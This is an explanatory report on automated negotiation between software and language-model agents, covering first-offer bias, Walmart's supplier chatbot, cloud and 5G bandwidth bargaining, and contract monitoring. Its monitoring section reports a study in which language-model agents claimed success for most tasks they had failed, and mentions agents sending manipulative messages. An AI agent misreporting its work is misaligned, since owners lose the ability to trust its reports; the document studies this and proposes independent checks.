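All the models strongly preferred the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. In a separate test of list order, the leading models showed almost no preference for the business at the top, so the bias was toward the business that answered first. A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equal offers, but Bansal and colleagues warn that the habit would shut out better offers that came later. Video firms would then have more reason to reply quickly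 than to cut prices. If one firm's agent offered 6-hour delivery at $120 within a second and another offered it at $95 a minute later, a customer whose agent took the first offer would pay $25 more.

The marketplace could set a deadline for bids, as the Contract Net does, and pass all the offers to the consumer agent together once it expires, so that a quick reply would bring no advantage. An ordinary program could rank the offers by price and delivery time. The language model would still be useful for finding out what the customer wants and asking the firms about anything missing from their offers.

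## Where has automated negotiation been used to provide services?

Most of the agents described so far bargained in simulations and competitions. Anthropic's Project Deal involved trades of real goods, but only among the employees of one company. Commercial use is much rarer, and in the best-known case only one side uses software to negotiate.

| Field | What the agents did | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
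| Procurement | A buyer's software bargained with human suppliers | Live, with real contracts |
| Cloud computing | Consumer and provider agents bargained over computing capacity | Prototypes and simulations |
| Mobile networks | Rival users' agents divided one network's capacity | Two test networks and one simulation |
| Manufacturing | Products' agents requested work from four companies | Simulation on one computer |
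| Data storage | A program checked whether consumer agents had finished their tasks | Live data service, with test tasks |

### Walmart's smaller suppliers

Walmart has too many suppliers for its buyers to negotiate with each one, so it gave many of the smaller ones standard terms. In 2021 its Canadian business tested a chatbot from Pactum, a company that sells negotiation software. The chatbot negotiated price and payment terms in writing with a person at each supplier.

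Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues (2022), in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, report that Walmart's chatbot reached a deal with 64% of the 89 suppliers in the pilot, against a target of 20%. Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

DeWitt worked for Walmart, so the account is not independent. The figures also cover only the buyer's gains. Suppliers bear a cost when they are paid later, and the published results don't show whether the deals created any surplus or only shifted it from suppliers to Walmart.

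On a $105 video job, a saving of 1.5% is $1.58, which would not pay for a minute or two of a buyer's time. The chatbot is worthwhile because it can negotiate with many suppliers at little extra cost. The pilot compared it with a standard contract that nobody had negotiated, so the results don't show how it would compare with a skilled human buyer.

### Cloud computing

Cloud computing seems better suited to bargaining between two agents because software already orders and delivers the service. A provider has reason to cut its price when its servers are idle and raise it when they are full.

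Pittl and colleagues searched for published strategies that let cloud consumers and providers exchange several rounds of offers, and kept 26 papers from 230 results. Although the survey appeared in 2025, they ran the search in June 2018 and excluded papers published before 2014, so it doesn't cover what companies have adopted since 2018.

Few of the 26 papers described a complete agent. Six gave no method for scoring an offer, 11 gave no rule for accepting one, and 11 did not explain how to make a counter-offer. Eighteen used their own protocols or adapted existing ones, which makes the strategies hard to compare. The researchers had built only prototypes, and almost none had published maintained code that a company could install.

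Some negotiation strategies suit real data centres. In one, the provider agent prices each resource according to how busy it is. For example, a video company with idle processors and nearly full disks would discount processing but not storage. Another paper describes agents for resellers, which can buy capacity while it is cheap and look for customers later, or sign a customer first and then look for capacity.

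Commercial providers found simpler ways than negotiation to respond to demand. Amazon rents virtual machines, which are shares of a server that work like separate computers, under long contracts, by the hour, or on a spot market whose price follows supply and demand. Spot customers had to name the highest hourly price they would pay until Amazon dropped that requirement in 2017. The spot market lets Amazon fill idle machines by changing one public price instead of negotiating with each customer. It is less useful to customers who want unusual terms, though some other providers let customers choose the size of their machines.

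Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange company, helped found a neutral marketplace for cloud capacity that opened in 2015 and closed in 2016. The trade press blamed immature technology. Only four providers had joined, three German and one Czech, so the failure is evidence that a marketplace needs enough sellers. The marketplace helped customers compare prices for virtual machines before buying, but it did not test automated bargaining.

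### Rival users of one mobile network

Several companies can share a mobile operator's radio equipment. These tenants may be smaller phone companies, factories or online services, and they want different things from the network. Their agreements usually fix the service in advance, although the signal can change within minutes.

In *Symbiotic Agents* (Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein, 2025), tenants' agents negotiated a single data rate, in megabits per second (Mbps), for the part of a 5G network they shared, and renegotiated whenever conditions changed. Each tenant's agent ran on a language model, and the operator's agent mediated. The experiment used a real single-cell test network and replayed signal quality recorded from moving vehicles.

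| Time | Signal | Tenants' requests (Mbps) | Agreed rate (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Good | 100, 50 and 10 | 51 |
| 200 seconds | Poor, with at most 30 Mbps possible | 20, 20 and 0 | 13 |
| 300 seconds | Poor | All chose to switch off | 0 |
| 400 seconds | Good again | Renegotiated | 55 |

Over the whole route, the agents used 44% less radio capacity than a fixed agreement to supply 55 Mbps. Much of the saving came from supplying less. During the poor spell, the tenants accepted 13 Mbps and then nothing, while under the fixed agreement capacity was still used to try to reach 55 Mbps. The researchers didn't measure what the lost service was worth to the tenants, so the saving doesn't show a gain in social welfare.

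The mediator looks for a balance that Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein define with a formula. In simplified notation, it chooses the rates that maximise

−a × Σ(xᵢ − dᵢ)² − c × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² − b × (x̄ − t)²

Here dᵢ is the rate tenant i requested, xᵢ is the rate proposed for it, x̄ is the average proposal and t is the operator's preferred rate. The three terms, weighted by a, b and c, penalise distance from each tenant's request, differences among the proposals and distance from the operator's preference.

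If every tenant has the same weight, the average that maximises this formula lies between the tenants' average request and the operator's preferred rate, so the mediator isn't neutral. Tenants also gain by exaggerating. Suppose one tenant wants 10 Mbps, another wants 60, and the operator's preference has almost no weight. Honest requests lead to about 35 Mbps. If the second tenant asks for 100, the result rises to about 55, close to the 60 it wanted.

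Before the agents talk, an ordinary program runs this calculation 100 times with slightly different requests and gives every agent the resulting range. Each agent must stay within the range or explain why it didn't. Agents using GPT-4o missed the formula's best rate by an average of 9.0 Mbps without the range and 0.6 Mbps with it. But a well-tuned version of the program, working alone, missed by 0.9 Mbps. The language models could turn an instruction such as "minimise cost" into a request and explain the outcome to their owners, but they did little to make the division more accurate.

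*Agoran* (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025), a related system from the same laboratory, lets agents choose among complete packages of bandwidth, computing, transmission power and storage. The agents represent three services: one that needs high data rates, one that needs short delays, and one that connects many cheap devices. A program searches for possible packages, discards any that another package beats on all four of total data rate, delay, cost and energy, and offers three of the rest. Each agent picks one and gives its reasons, and a mediator keeps recommending compromises until all the agents accept the same package.

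On a private 5G test network, compared with a fixed division, this raised the data rate negotiated for the first service by 37%, cut the delay negotiated for the second by 73%, and used 8.3% less radio capacity. These gains are more informative than the 44% saving because the services improved while the network used less capacity.

The system also has a judging agent that can warn or fine tenants' agents for manipulative messages and give them credits for constructive ones. The researchers tested only the warnings. Warned agents ended about 20% closer to the group's agreement than hostile agents that received no warning. The judge correctly flagged 230 of 270 hostile messages, but it also flagged 12 of 180 that were only disagreeable. A fine for such a message would punish a tenant for bargaining hard. The judge and the mediator both belong to the broker that runs the marketplace, which may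 have interests of its own.

Neither test network had paying customers. A third design has run only in simulation and has no mediator. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025), two agents negotiated how to divide 100 megahertz of bandwidth and 100 gigahertz of computing capacity. One agent's service had to keep delays under 50 milliseconds and the other's under 10. The agents exchanged proposals for up to five rounds, and each could test a proposal on a private simulation of its own service.

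In one version, the agents planned for the average delay. In the other, they looked at the average of the very worst cases, raised that figure if the simulation's results varied widely, and aimed to stay below 80% of the limit. The results cover 200 negotiations:

| Agents planned for | Breaches of the 10-millisecond limit | Typical energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 11 | 26% to 30% |
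| Worst cases | 0 | 2% to 15% |

Seeing no breaches in 200 trials is still consistent with a true breach rate of up to about 1.5%. The researchers were aiming for much higher reliability, since their worst-case measure covers the slowest one in 100,000 outcomes.

Whether the extra caution pays depends on the penalty. Suppose the video firm has a 10% chance of missing the six-hour deadline and would owe $30 if it did. That risk costs $3 on average, so the firm shouldn't spend $10 on spare servers to remove it. On a network that controls machinery, one late message may cause far greater losses, which would make the spare capacity worth its cost.

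### Machines that request their own work

German manufacturers and standards bodies have developed the Asset Administration Shell, a common digital description for industrial equipment and products. It lists what a machine can do or what work a product needs. In *Decentralized Multi-Stage Service Negotiation in Value Networks with Proactive AAS*, Dietrich, Ellwein and colleagues (2026) attached agents to these descriptions so that a product's agent could hire companies for one production step after another.

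The agents follow a German industrial standard based on the Contract Net. A product's agent picks the cheapest suitable offer and can't make a counter-offer. Companies can mark details such as manufacturing costs as private and show other details to customers.

The example product was a small metal multi-tool. The four companies that supplied, milled and engraved the parts and assembled the tools were sections of a university testbed in Stuttgart. In the experiment, software on one computer simulated each step by waiting for as long as it would have taken, without running any machines.

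The test involved requests for work on five products, including some that the companies could not fully make. When each provider answered requests in order of arrival, the run took 547.8 seconds. When providers collected requests for a few seconds and matched each service to the request with the closest quality requirement, it took 487.7 seconds, or 11% less. Passing messages between two groups of companies through an intermediary caused no noticeable delay. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the system scales to many companies.

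The result concerns scheduling, since no agent negotiated a price down and the providers' prices were mostly estimates. The agents also request each step in a chain of jobs only after the previous steps are complete, so a product could be milled and then left unfinished because no engraver will take it. Some products in the experiment did end up incomplete. Stein and colleagues' flexible agent could reduce this risk by booking later steps in advance.

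### After the agents sign

A deal is only useful if someone can tell whether the other side has kept it. Under WS-Agreement, a promise can be fulfilled, violated or not determined. The last result matters because a broken sensor or a missing record doesn't prove a breach.

Sometimes the provider can correct a problem before it becomes serious. In the first mobile network experiment, a small program compared the agreed data rate with the measured one and adjusted the tenants' share of radio capacity:

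new share = current share + K × (agreed rate − measured rate)

In one example, the agreed rate was 54 Mbps but the network delivered only 30 Mbps using half its capacity, so the program raised the share of capacity to 70%. A language model changed the parameter K when corrections took too many steps. When the signal was too poor to reach the agreed rate even at full capacity, the operator's agent reopened the negotiation, and no one paid a penalty.

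Most monitoring checks the provider, but Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, check the consumer agent, which may tell its owner that a task is complete when it is not. They tested seven language models as agents on a live data service that stores files at several sites. In each of its eight attempts, a model had to copy a file to a particular site within 30 seconds and confirm that it had arrived.

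The agents missed the deadline in 23 of the 56 attempts and reported success in 21 of those 23. In six of the false reports, the agent had looked at the destination and found nothing there. In five, it had treated the service's acceptance of the request as proof that the file had arrived. The agents also failed to report nine of the 33 copies that did arrive on time.

When Orzechowski and colleagues gave the agents the exact condition and deadline, missed deadlines fell from 23 to eight. The agents' reporting improved much less, and they still reported six of those eight as successes.

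The proposed remedy is a separate program that decides when a task is complete. A person or a management system writes the test before the agent starts, and the agent can't change it. The program reads the service's state every three seconds until the deadline. If the test fails, the agent may try again or wait, but the missed deadline stays on the record.

For the video job, the test might be whether a file of the right length and resolution has reached the consumer's storage within six hours. If the file arrives five minutes late, the consumer can use the video and still claim the penalty. In the copying task, the program checked the number of bytes but not their content, so a similar test for the video could accept a damaged file of the right size.

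Of 112 further attempts at the copying task, half with an artificial delay, the program accepted 109 as complete and closed three as unverified. Later checks contradicted none of the 109 acceptances. Checking and retrying raised the cost of running the two language models with itemised bills by 5% to 17%.

Simpler checks did worse. A second language model that read only the agent's transcript accepted none of the 23 failures, but it did not confirm 20 of the 33 successes. Reading the destination once, when the agent reported, led to only one mistake in the copying task. In a second task, deleting a file from every site, the same check accepted nine of 16 failures.

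Deciding who caused a breach is harder. The program attributes the breach to the agent if the agent never made a valid request in time, and to the service if a valid request produced no result by the deadline. With the artificial delay, this method identified the cause correctly in all 37 attempts where the delay left visible evidence. In another 18, it left none because the agent had made no valid request. For 39 failures without an artificial delay, one of the researchers judged the cause without seeing the program's answer, and the two matched in 28.

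Agreement of 72% is good enough for choosing whether to retry or wait, since a wrong choice only wastes time, but it is a weak basis for charging a penalty. If the consumer agent sent the video firm the wrong file and the firm's servers were also slow, each company could blame the other. They would need a record that both trust, and probably a person or an agreed arbitrator to settle disputes. Other researchers have proposed protecting a provider's measurements with secure hardware and cryptographic proofs, so that the provider can't alter them afterwards.

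### Why so few companies use it

Fixed prices are probably the strongest competitor to automated negotiation. They require no agents, no protocol and no statement of what the customer wants. In the earlier example with hidden costs and values, a fixed price captured nearly as much of the possible gain as the best bargaining rules. Negotiation beat fixed prices in An's simulated cloud market, but his agents knew more about costs than real ones would. Gains of this size may not cover the cost of building and supervising agents for a single $105 job.

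Older agents needed a score and a weight for every item, and the effort of providing these was a real obstacle. Among the 26 cloud papers, Pittl and colleagues found only one that addressed how to obtain the weights, by asking users to rate each item's importance from 0 to 10. Language models have made it easier to state preferences. In Project Deal, an agent could start trading after a short interview, though an interview cannot supply a figure that the owner has never worked out.

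The law is a less convincing explanation, at least for simple contracts. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts formed by two electronic agents even if no person reviewed the terms. An agent's owner is generally responsible for its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information that its website chatbot gave a customer. Companies therefore have a reason to set firm limits on what their agents may sign, but none of the studies here measured whether legal worries have kept companies from using automated negotiation.

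There is more evidence for distrusting negotiating agents than for trusting them. Some language models signed contracts at a loss, and others reported unfinished work as complete. People will deal with the software when they can see and control their own side of the bargain. In Walmart's pilot, 83% of the suppliers found the chatbot easy to use, and each supplier decided for itself whether to accept. A company that leaves both the bargaining and the checking to an agent loses that safeguard, unless a separate program checks the price before the agent signs and the work before anyone pays.
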